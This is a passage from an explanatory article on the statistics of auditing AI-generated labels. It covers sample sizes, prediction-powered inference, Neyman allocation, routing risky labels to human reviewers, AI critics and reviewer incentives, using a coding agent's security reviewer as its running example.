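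| Situation | What experts should label | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An important kind of case has no labels | Some of that kind, before anything else | Strong in principle, with few direct tests |
| Few labels, and the model is new to the task | Easy, typical cases | Theory and image classifiers |
| The model probably has the knowledge, but hard labels are expensive or often wrong | Mostly easy cases | Good for 2024 models, disputed since |
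| Plenty of data and accurate labels | Cases near the boundary | Theory and image classifiers |
| Reinforcement learning, and the model solves most problems | The hardest problems it sometimes solves | Consistent, but only slightly better than random |
| Reinforcement learning, and the model fails most problems | Easy and medium problems | Two studies of small models, with one conflicting result |

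A team that doesn't know which row applies should probably label a mixture. *Table-r1* (2025) trained small models to answer questions about tables. Training on a shuffled mixture of all difficulties gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for easy and medium problems alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a model answers problems and learns from a stronger model's feedback. Training on very easy problems and training on very hard ones gave final scores within two points of each other, and both generally did worse than training on a more varied set.

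Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Today's best models solve every problem in some of these datasets, so the problems worth labeling are increasingly those that experts find slow and difficult to label. That makes easy-to-hard generalization more valuable if it works, but also harder to check. Even if the coding team trains its agent only on easy changes, the programmers still have to label some hard ones carefully to find out whether the training carried over to them.

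## How many human checks does it take to measure the quality of AI labels?

Suppose an AI reviewer has labelled 10,000 of the agent's changes as secure or insecure, and the programmers want to know how far to trust it. Auditing one label takes half an hour, so even the full 1,000 hours would cover only a fifth of the labels.

### A plain random audit

The simplest audit picks n labels at random and counts the wrong ones. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the share in the sample has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from p) of

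√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the team expects about 10% of labels to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.03² ≈ 384 checks, or 192 hours. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many checks. 384 checks give about the same margin for a million AI labels as for 10,000.

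A team that expects almost no errors can calculate how high the error rate could be if the audit finds none. If 1% of labels were wrong, the chance of 300 random checks finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 checks find no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in the 300 checks raises this upper limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. When n checks find no errors, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error, which is more than the team's budget allows.

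Dividing the labels into groups with different error rates can make an audit more precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped models' answers by the models' reported confidence. The models were often badly overconfident, but this didn't bias the audit, because the confidence scores only sorted the answers into groups. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each group received checks in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when every group received the same number. By the formula above, a plain random sample would be off by about 2.8 points. Grouping with proportional checks therefore takes about a fifth fewer checks than a plain random sample to reach the same precision, but giving the same number of checks to groups of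 very different sizes is less precise than not grouping.

### Letting the AI labels do part of the work

The team may also want to know what share of the changes is insecure. AI labels can help to answer that even if they are biased. Let Y be 1 if a programmer would judge a change insecure and 0 otherwise, and let F be the AI's label on the same scale. Then

average of Y = average of F + average of (Y − F)

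The AI can supply the first average on the right from thousands of changes. The programmers only need to estimate the second, the average correction, from a random sample. This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Suppose the AI flags 12% of 10,000 changes. The programmers check 400 other changes from the same source and find that the AI wrongly flagged 20 of them and missed 4 insecure ones. The average correction is (4 − 20)/400, or −4 percentage points, so they estimate that 8% of changes are insecure. The method has no systematic error, however biased the AI is, as long as the programmers' labels are right and both sets of changes come from the same population.

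With N AI labels and n separate human checks, the variance of the estimate (its standard error squared) is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

When AI labels are plentiful, the first term is close to zero. The saving then depends on how much smaller Var(Y − F) is than Var(Y), the variance when people work alone. If half of all changes are insecure, Var(Y) is 0.25. If the AI disagrees with the programmers on 10% of changes, equally often in each direction, Y − F is +1 for 5% of changes, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The team then needs 60% fewer human labels, such as 160 instead of 400. If the team had only 1,600 AI labels to combine with those 160 checks, the estimate would be as precise as one from 320 human labels alone.

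That example is favourable. If only 10% of changes are insecure and the AI still disagrees on 10%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.10, and the correction is worse than ignoring the AI. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the AI labels by a number λ:

λ × average of F + average of (Y − λF)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI labels, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. With plentiful AI labels, the best λ is Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). The variance per check is then Var(Y)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. The table covers the case where disagreements are equally common in each direction.

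| Insecure changes | Disagreement | Variance, people alone | Variance, plain correction | Best λ | Variance, tuned correction | Human labels saved by tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.072 | 20% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 24% |

In the last row, the AI agrees with the programmers 98% of the time but saves only a quarter of the labels, because it misses half of the insecure changes.

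With enough human labels, the tuned version does at least as well as using human labels alone. But the team has to estimate λ from those same labels, and Choi and colleagues cite studies in which estimating it added considerable uncertainty when there were few labels.

The plain correction can also increase error on real data. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used three datasets and three AI models to estimate differences between groups, such as the difference in hate speech rates between Twitter and Reddit. With 300 human-labelled comments and no AI, the hate speech estimates were typically off by 5.2 points. Adding the plain correction raised this to between 5.7 and 6.3 points, depending on the model. It also slightly increased the error on a dataset of protest events with all three models.

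A more flexible correction reduced the error in all nine combinations of dataset and model. It trains a small model to predict the human label from the AI's output and some background information about the text. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the best version would need roughly 15% to 38% fewer human labels to reach the same error as human labels alone. Some of this improvement may come from the background information, which the estimate from human labels alone didn't use to predict labels.

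Wang and Li also found that the correction worked better when they kept the AI's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. A team should therefore store those probabilities when it collects AI labels, even if it has no immediate use for them.

### Dividing checks among tasks

The programmers may want several numbers at once, such as separate failure rates for login code and documentation. Suppose task q has importance w_q, a cost per check of c_q and a variance per check of A_q. After n_q checks, one more reduces the weighted variance by about w_q A_q/n_q². Applying the last-dollar rule, the team should make this reduction per dollar equal across tasks, which means choosing

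n_q in proportion to √(w_q A_q / c_q)

This is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published the underlying idea in 1934.

Suppose two equally important tasks have variances of 0.04 and 0.25, and their checks cost the same. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.5, so the best split under Neyman's rule is 2:5. With 700 checks, an even split gives a total variance of 0.04/350 + 0.25/350 = 0.00083. A split of 200 and 500 gives 0.00070, about 16% less. If checks on the second task cost four times as much, the best split becomes 4:5. When the variances are similar, an even split is almost as good. With variances of 0.20 and 0.25, for example, the best split reduces the total by only 0.3%.

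The team doesn't know the variances in advance, but it can estimate them as it collects labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* proposes a method that starts every task with three human labels. The method uses the labels collected so far to estimate each task's λ and the variance that remains after the AI correction. It adds an allowance for uncertainty so that a task isn't neglected just because its first few labels happened to make its variance look low. The next label then goes to the task where it should reduce the variance most per dollar.

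In simulations with 100 tasks, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels to match the accuracy of equal shares. In a real survey of 68 questions, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, it saved at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal shares gave more accurate estimates.

The method had less to gain on the survey because the survey's questions varied less in difficulty than the simulated tasks. It also had trouble with yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happen to give the same answer, the estimated variance is close to zero, and the method moves on to other questions while its estimate is still wrong.

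The AI predictions weren't much help either. The AI gave the same answer for everyone on 21 questions, and on another five its answers tended to go in the opposite direction from people's, so the best λ for all 26 was zero. People also changed their answers between two waves of the survey in ways that no AI could have predicted. Even an ideal allocation combined with the AI correction would have needed only 10% to 12% fewer human labels than equal shares without the AI.

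Adaptive allocation helped more when tasks also differed in importance and cost. When the researchers made the survey questions differ in all three respects, adaptive allocation had up to 40% less error than equal shares. The coding team might therefore start with equal numbers of checks and adjust them after each batch, particularly if some mistakes matter far more than others.

### Checking doubtful labels more often

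The team can also make some labels within a single task more likely to be checked than others. Suppose the AI reviewer is confident about 8,000 of its labels, of which 2% are wrong, and unsure about the other 2,000, of which 30% are wrong. The true error rate is 7.6%. If the programmers check 100 confident labels and 300 doubtful ones, they will find about 2 + 90 = 92 errors in 400 checks, which looks like an error rate of 23%.

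The weights described earlier for chosen training examples, called *inverse-probability weights*, remove the bias here too. A confident label had a 1 in 80 chance of being checked, so each error found among the confident labels counts as 80. Each error found among the doubtful ones counts as 6.67. The total is 2 × 80 + 90 × 6.67 = 760 errors in 10,000 labels, which matches the true error rate. If the team only wants to find and correct wrong labels, it doesn't need the weights.

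Too much targeting also makes the estimate less precise, as the table shows for 400 checks.

| Checks of confident labels | Checks of doubtful labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to chance (plain random sample) | Left to chance | 1.32 |
| 320 | 80 | 1.20 |
| 220 | 180 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 380 | 2.55 |

The best plan again follows Neyman's rule, which makes a doubtful label about 3.3 times as likely to be checked as a confident one. More than half of the checks still go to confident labels because there are so many of them. This plan would be as precise as the plain random sample with about 41% fewer checks. With only 20 checks of confident labels, a single error among them would count as 400 errors in the estimate.

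*Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, combines this kind of targeting with prediction-powered inference. The AI's labels and uncertainty guide which labels humans check, and the weighted corrections remove the bias. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that, for a method of this kind, the best chance of checking a label is proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given everything the team knows before the check. Every label also needs a minimum chance of being checked, so that no weight becomes very large.

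This standard deviation measures how unpredictable the human label is, not how unsure the AI is. In a simulation with three AI judges, a rule that used earlier checks to learn where human labels were hard to predict needed 10.4% fewer checks than random selection. Choosing labels the judges were unsure about worked no better than random selection, and choosing those they disagreed on was markedly worse. The judges had little information about which cases people would find ambiguous, so their uncertainty may be a better guide elsewhere. A team can test this by checking a small random sample first.

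### Stopping when the answer is clear

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for a team checking the results after each batch and stopping once the interval seems narrow enough or the error rate seems low enough. If the team calculates a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, and the team may stop at one that does.

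Gao and colleagues' method produces intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops checking. For each possible value of the quantity, the method in effect gives a gambler $1 to bet against that value, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the method rejects a value once its gambler has $20. The remaining values form the interval, and the chance of ever rejecting the true value is at most 5%.

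They tested it by estimating how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Three cheaper models supplied the AI labels. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative that also allowed early stopping. For the same width, it needed about 15% fewer human labels on a dataset about the political leaning of news articles and 17% fewer on one about misinformation.

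Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels, though. The true agreement rate was about 62%, so by the standard formula, a random audit with a size fixed in advance would need only about 360 human labels, and no help from AI, to produce an interval of the same width. A team that knows how precise its answer must be should fix the sample size beforehand. Early stopping makes more sense for continuous monitoring, or when a clear result could come long before the planned end.

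### When AI labels aren't free

Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human checks and still cost more overall. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for dividing a budget between a cheap AI rater and an expensive human one. The basic trade-off is simple to calculate for a single average.

Suppose again that half the changes are insecure and the AI disagrees with the programmers on 10% of them. Each human check takes half an hour and costs $30, and the team wants a standard error of 2.5 points. Without AI labels, the team needs 400 checks, which cost $12,000. If the AI labels N changes and the programmers check a random n of them, the variance is (0.25 − 0.10)/N + 0.10/n. At $0.05 per AI label, about 170 checks and 4,100 AI labels are enough, and together they cost about $5,300.

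At $20 per AI label, within the range Anthropic gives for an AI code review, the cheapest combination is 320 checks and 480 AI labels. It costs $19,200, well above the cost of using people alone. In this example, AI labels save money only if they cost less than about $7 each. But if the company already runs an AI review on every change for other reasons, the labels add nothing to the cost of the audit.

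### When the judge is no better than the model

AI judges also save fewer human labels than their accuracy suggests. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. They used human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts right answers (a) and wrong ones (b). If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the earlier correction for a known label error rate gives the model's accuracy as

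(q − b)/(a − b)

When a and b are close together, this formula greatly magnifies any error in estimating them. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs of model and judge needed fewer human labels than direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but estimating its error rates took four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The largest saving was 31% of labels, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, none of the 56 pairs saved any labels. Choi and colleagues assumed unlimited free AI judgments and an ideal mixture of right and wrong answers for the human checks, so real savings would be smaller.

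This poor result is partly due to the correction method. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, using the judge takes about 1.9 times as many human labels as direct checking. Tuned prediction-powered inference with the same judge takes about a third fewer labels than direct checking.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that no correction can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Suppose both are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. In the best case, the judge rejects all of the model's wrong answers, and its only errors are right answers that it also rejects. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.47, so the tuned correction saves 47%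 of the labels. If both are right 80% of the time, the most it can save is 37.5%. The saving approaches 50% only as both approach perfect accuracy.

This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them. It doesn't apply to a judge with an advantage that makes it more accurate than the model, such as access to the reference answer or hidden test results.

Answering some questions about an AI reviewer takes far more human labels than measuring its error rate. Suppose two AI reviewers give identical labels but differ in their confidence, and the team wants to accept the most confident labels without a check. The better reviewer is less confident when it is wrong, so human labels can decide the comparison even on examples where the two reviewers agree. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many human labels would settle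 such a choice with certainty in 108 comparisons. On average, the smallest sufficient set contained 56% to 57% of the examples. An estimate that allows some error would need fewer.

### Finding out what the AI missed

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 1,000 of the 10,000 changes as insecure. The programmers check all 1,000 and find that 60 are. They now know that 940 of the alarms were false, but they don't know how many of the 9,000 changes the AI passed are insecure. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checks inside the flagged set can't give any useful limit on what the AI missed, so the programmers also have to check a sample of the changes it passed.

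The next table shows what they could conclude, with 95% confidence, if they checked a random sample of those 9,000 changes and found no insecure ones.

| Checks, all clean | Hours | Most insecure changes the AI could have missed | Least share of insecure changes it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 87 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 71% |
| 3,140 | 1,570 | 6 | 91% |

After 300 clean checks, the team can say that fewer than 1% of the passed changes are insecure, but the AI might still have missed more insecure changes than it caught. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the AI missed no more than 0.5% of all items, the AI may have missed half of the relevant ones.

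They also proved that cleverer sampling can't greatly reduce the number of checks needed for such a guarantee. To rule out m missed cases among N₀ passed ones, any valid audit needs a number of checks roughly proportional to N₀/m, even if it adapts as results come in. The team could do better only by assuming something about where the missed cases are, for example that the AI gave them higher risk scores than other passed changes.

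The guarantee applies only to the version of the AI reviewer that the team audited. If the programmers find a missed security hole and adjust the reviewer to catch similar ones, they can't count the same sample as evidence that the new version is safe. They have to draw a fresh random sample from the changes that the new version passes.

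## Which AI labels should people correct, and do they catch the errors?

An audit can show how many AI labels are wrong while correcting only a few of them. To correct as many errors as possible, a team can have an AI label everything, give each label a risk score and send the riskiest labels to people. This is called *routing*.

Suppose the AI reviewer has labelled 10,000 changes, 800 of them wrongly, and the programmers have time for 1,000 half-hour checks. Random checks would cover about 80 of the errors. If the 1,000 labels the AI is least confident in contain half the errors, checking those labels would cover 400. If the programmers catch only 70% of those errors, they fix 280, which leaves 520 wrong labels and an error rate of 5.2%.

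They may also change right labels into wrong ones. Let p be the chance that a label is wrong, r the share of wrong labels that a reviewer fixes, and s the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. A check improves the labels on average only if pr is larger than (1 − p)s, or

p > s/(r + s)

If the programmers fix 70% of wrong labels and spoil 5% of right ones, a label is worth checking only if it has more than a 6.7% chance of being wrong. Checking helps a great deal in the riskiest tenth, where 40% of labels are wrong, but does more harm than good in the rest, where only 4.4% are wrong. Checking only the riskiest tenth leaves 550 wrong labels, including the 30 that the programmers spoil, while checking all 10,000 would leave 700.

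### How many labels can people leave unchecked?

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method for choosing how many AI labels people should check. A team using it picks a maximum error rate for the finished dataset, such as 5%, and how certain it wants to be of meeting that rate, such as 95%. People label a small random sample. Starting with the AI's most confident labels, the team then considers leaving progressively more unchecked. At each step, it uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the whole dataset that would be both unchecked and wrong. It stops when that limit passes 5%, and people label everything that remains.

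For example, suppose 500 random checks find 10 errors among labels with at least 90% confidence. Leaving all such labels unchecked would add an estimated 2 percentage points to the error rate, with an upper limit of about 3.4, so the team can try a lower cut-off. If the people label correctly, the guarantee holds however bad the AI's confidence scores are, because bad scores only mean that people have to label more.

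The table shows results for three text tasks labelled by GPT-4o and one image task labelled by an older image classifier. In 95% of runs, the final error rate was no higher than the figure shown. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated share of labels that a team could leave to the AI if it checked labels at random and already knew the AI's error rate.

| Task | AI labels wrong | Labels left to the AI | Final error rate | Left to the AI with random checks |
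|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 23.1% |

The method hardly beat random checks on political bias, and it did worse on misinformation, partly because it has to allow for not knowing the AI's error rate. A simple rule of checking every label with less than about 90% confidence left half of the misinformation labels unchecked, but the resulting error rate of 7.1% was above the target.

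Better risk scores helped much more than a better cut-off could. If a model is overconfident on one group of examples and underconfident on another, people waste time checking the second group. Adjusting GPT-4o's confidence for the political leaning of each news source raised the share of labels left to the AI from 13.7% to 16.7%. Candès and colleagues also trained a small model to choose between GPT-4o's label and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for each article and to estimate the risk of error. Combining the two models this way saved 42% of the expert labels, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone and 8% for Claude alone.

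### Checking labels as they arrive

The coding agent keeps submitting changes, so the team may have to decide whether to check each label as it comes in. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of the AI's errors that nobody checks. This can be a much stricter target than limiting the share of all labels that are wrong. If 800 of 10,000 labels are wrong, leaving at most 5% of the errors unchecked allows 40 to remain, while allowing at most 5% of all labels to be wrong leaves up to 500.

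In the simplest version, people check every label whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-check a small share of the others. The threshold moves only when a check finds an error:

change in threshold = η(1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the probability that a label is checked, α is the target and η is the step size. Suppose the target is 10% and people spot-check 5% of confident labels. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η, while an error found in a spot check raises it by 17η. The threshold therefore stays level when people find 170 errors below it for every one they find in a spot check. The spot-checked error represents about 20 errors among the confident labels, 19 of them unchecked. Adding the 170 errors below the threshold gives 190 in total, so the unchecked share is 19 out of 190, which matches the 10% target.

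On average, the share of unchecked errors differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of AI errors

where γ is the spot-check rate. If η and γ are both 0.05, this is 5 percentage points after 800 errors and 1 point after 4,000. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data or the confidence scores. But a single error found in a spot check then raises the threshold by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people have to check nearly everything for a while. A smaller step size avoids the jump but makes the guarantee weaker.

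Gibbs and colleagues tested this method and two refinements by replaying datasets that already had human labels. On two text tasks and two sets of photographs, the share of unchecked errors stayed close to the target. The refinement that saved the most checks often saved nearly as many as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight, but it went slightly over the target on ImageNet.

The guarantee again assumes that people correct every error in the labels they check. If 10% of errors go unchecked and reviewers catch 70% of the rest, they correct only 63% of all errors.

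### Using a second model as a critic

The risk score can also come from another model. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACT, in which one model labels the data, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people correct the riskiest ones. The researchers set the human budget, the share of labels people check, equal to the first model's error rate. For example, GPT-4o was 88.5% accurate on one set of photographs, so people checked 11.5% of the labels.

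They then trained small models on the results. The table shows the models' test accuracy.

| Task | All human labels | AI labels only | Riskiest AI labels corrected | Share checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| Types of clothing | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 21.8% |
| Car models | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Emotion in tweets | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 18.0% |
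| Irony in tweets | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 33.8% |
| Questions about medical scans | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 30.2% |

Correcting the riskiest labels closed about 80% to 90% of the gap between AI and human labels on four of the six tasks, but only about 60% on clothing and 55% on car models. These results came from training with a modified loss that treats checked and unchecked labels differently. With an ordinary loss, accuracy on the medical questions was 61.8%, barely better than with AI labels alone. Another version of the loss gave very large weights to labels unlikely to be checked, and accuracy on car models fell to 11.5%.

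To fix every error, a team must check at least as many labels as there are errors, and that minimum is enough only if the critic ranks every wrong label above every right one. In the opening example, the minimum is 800 checks, which would still leave at least half the errors in place. A team that wants to fix most errors therefore needs to budget for extra checks, and how many depends on how well the critic ranks the labels.

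A different model usually made a better critic than the one that wrote the labels, though GPT-4o did well at criticising its own. Lin, Shi and colleagues suggest testing the available models on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic. They tested only classification, and used the datasets' own labels in place of human reviewers.

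### Routing comparisons between two answers

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find an AI's likely mistakes in labeling human preferences. GPT-4o first chooses the better answer in every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those choices. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, the label is probably right. If it scores the chosen answer much lower, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the range just above that, where the chosen answer scores somewhat lower than the rejected one or about the same. The researchers then retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

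When people labeled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7% of the pairs.

Choosing the right pairs for people to label wasn't enough. The full method also leaves doubtful AI labels out of training and repeats each human label several times. In a separate five-round test, it reached 87.7% on the first dataset. Without those two steps, the result was 75.8% with the same amount of human labelling and 75.7% with no human labels. The corrections had almost no effect because the remaining wrong labels outnumbered them. Discarding doubtful labels mattered as much as collecting good ones, as with the reference answers that Wang, Lu and colleagues studied.

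Xu and colleagues also trained assistants on the finished datasets. On the first dataset, their assistant beat the model it started from in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 55.7% for an assistant trained only on human labels and 52.5% for one whose human labels were chosen at random. They attribute the lead over all-human labels to their filtering, which also removes some noisy human labels.

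Human labels can also guide the AI directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI judges follow nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators and see up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set before they judge a new pair.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Half of the errors in the opening example lie outside the tenth of labels in which the AI reviewer is least confident. Suppose those errors are all race conditions, which the reviewer labels secure with high confidence. Routing by confidence, like uncertainty sampling, will keep skipping them.

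Gibbs and colleagues proved that if the data can change in any way over time and some errors have the highest possible confidence, no method that relies on a confidence threshold can guarantee much more than random checking. With a 10% target, people would have to check about 90% of the labels. These methods can do much better if the data stays similar over time, because they can then learn how common confident errors are.

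A team can look for such errors with a different kind of risk score. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied network attack detectors trained without examples of one type of attack. Its score compares the detector's label for each connection or device with its labels for related ones, and flags combinations that are unusual for something of that kind. Before changing the review queue, people check random pairs, each with one newly flagged case and one that would be dropped from the queue. They swap the remaining cases only if the newly flagged ones contain clearly more errors.

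With a budget to check 10% of cases, this method corrected 21% to 77% more errors on four tasks than checking the least confident cases first. The paired checks used 5% to 7% of the budget and limited the damage when the new score was bad. On a control task, checking the least confident cases first corrected 1,120 errors, switching to the new score without testing it corrected 863, and testing it first corrected 1,097.

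Tao and Jiang chose their tasks after the fact and used the datasets' labels instead of real reviewers. Using an existing score, based on how close a case is to known examples of each class, corrected more errors than using theirs on two of the four tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence for comparing risk scores on real checks than for any particular score.

The coding team should also check some confident labels at random. A random 100 of the other 9,000 labels would include about four errors, and the programmers would notice about three. Correcting three labels directly fixes very little, but if all three errors involve race conditions, the team would know to search for more errors of that kind.

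### What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer

Most of these methods assume a perfect reviewer, and most of the experiments used stored labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) instead had 410 crowd workers mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

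The suggestions didn't save time. In the main dataset, workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They also adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the final labels. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so they hadn't stopped reading.

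When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the reference answers, the AI models' measured accuracy rose significantly. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse, but it does show that an audit can overstate the AI's accuracy when reviewers see its labels first. If 40 of 400 AI labels are wrong and reviewers accept 12 of those because they look plausible, the measured error rate is 7% instead of 10%. Prediction-powered inference can't remove this bias, because it assumes the human labels are correct. In an audit, reviewers should therefore record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

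### Time, fatigue and expertise

Longer checks catch more errors but cover fewer labels. In the opening example, 1,000 half-hour checks took 500 hours and fixed 280 errors. Suppose the next-riskiest thousand labels contain another 120 errors, bringing the total to 520. With 15-minute checks, the programmers could cover both groups in the same time, and they would fix more than 280 errors if they caught more than 54% of them. With one-hour checks, they could cover only the riskiest 500 labels. If those contain 240 errors, even perfect reviewers would fix fewer than 280.

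There is little recent evidence on how much accuracy people lose by working faster or by working longer without a break, and the loss has to be measured on the task itself. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of short stories, and annotators' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the ratings of one unusually fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady and whose ratings didn't distort the results. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to discard someone's work, but the study doesn't show whether the others' accuracy fell as they tired.

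Reviewers also need to be good enough to improve on the AI. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. Replacing all its labels with the trainees' labels would have made the dataset less accurate. The trainees might still have helped with the riskiest labels, where the AI does much worse than its average.

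### AI-written critiques

An AI can also write a critique that points the reviewer to possible faults. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than contractors working alone. The contractors with CriticGPT also reported more trivial or invented problems, though fewer than CriticGPT alone. According to a summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes.

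Critics that find more real faults tend to raise more false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The AI raised most of the human reviewers' concerns, especially the serious ones, but on four papers more than half of its comments matched no human concern. Some of those comments may have identified real problems that the human reviewers missed.

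Whether a critique helps depends on what reviewers do with the false alarms. Suppose 400 of the riskiest thousand labels are wrong, and critiques raise the share of these errors that programmers catch from 70% to 85%, which fixes 60 more. Suppose the critiques also wrongly flag 120 of the 600 right labels. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, dismissing them all takes 20 hours, the time needed for 40 checks, which is worthwhile for 60 more fixes. But if the programmers accept half of the false alarms, they introduce 60 new errors and the gain disappears.

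### Why careful checking stops paying

Even capable reviewers may stop looking closely if the AI is nearly always right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, modelled a reviewer who sees the AI's label and decides how much effort to put into checking it. In a simple version, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of its errors. The final label is then right with probability 1 − p + pe. Suppose full effort costs the reviewer half an hour, worth $30, and that effort e costs 30e² dollars, since the last errors are the hardest to find. If the team pays R dollars for each right label, the reviewer's expected gain is

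R(1 − p + pe) − 30e²

and the best effort for the reviewer is e = Rp/60. A reviewer who makes no effort still gets paid for every label the AI got right. As the AI improves, p shrinks and so does the reward for checking.

To keep the reviewer catching 80% of errors, the team has to pay $480 per correct label if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $4,800 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues proved that under any payment rule based only on the reviewer's accuracy, the expected cost rises without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated rules can slow this growth. The result covers bonuses for high overall accuracy, random checks against known answers and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. It assumes that the team can't fine reviewers for mistakes.

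Their remedy is to plant errors. On a random share ρ of tasks, the reviewer sees a deliberately wrong AI label, and earns a bonus b for correcting it. Since nobody can tell in advance which tasks these are, it pays to check them all. In the simple version,

e = ρb/60

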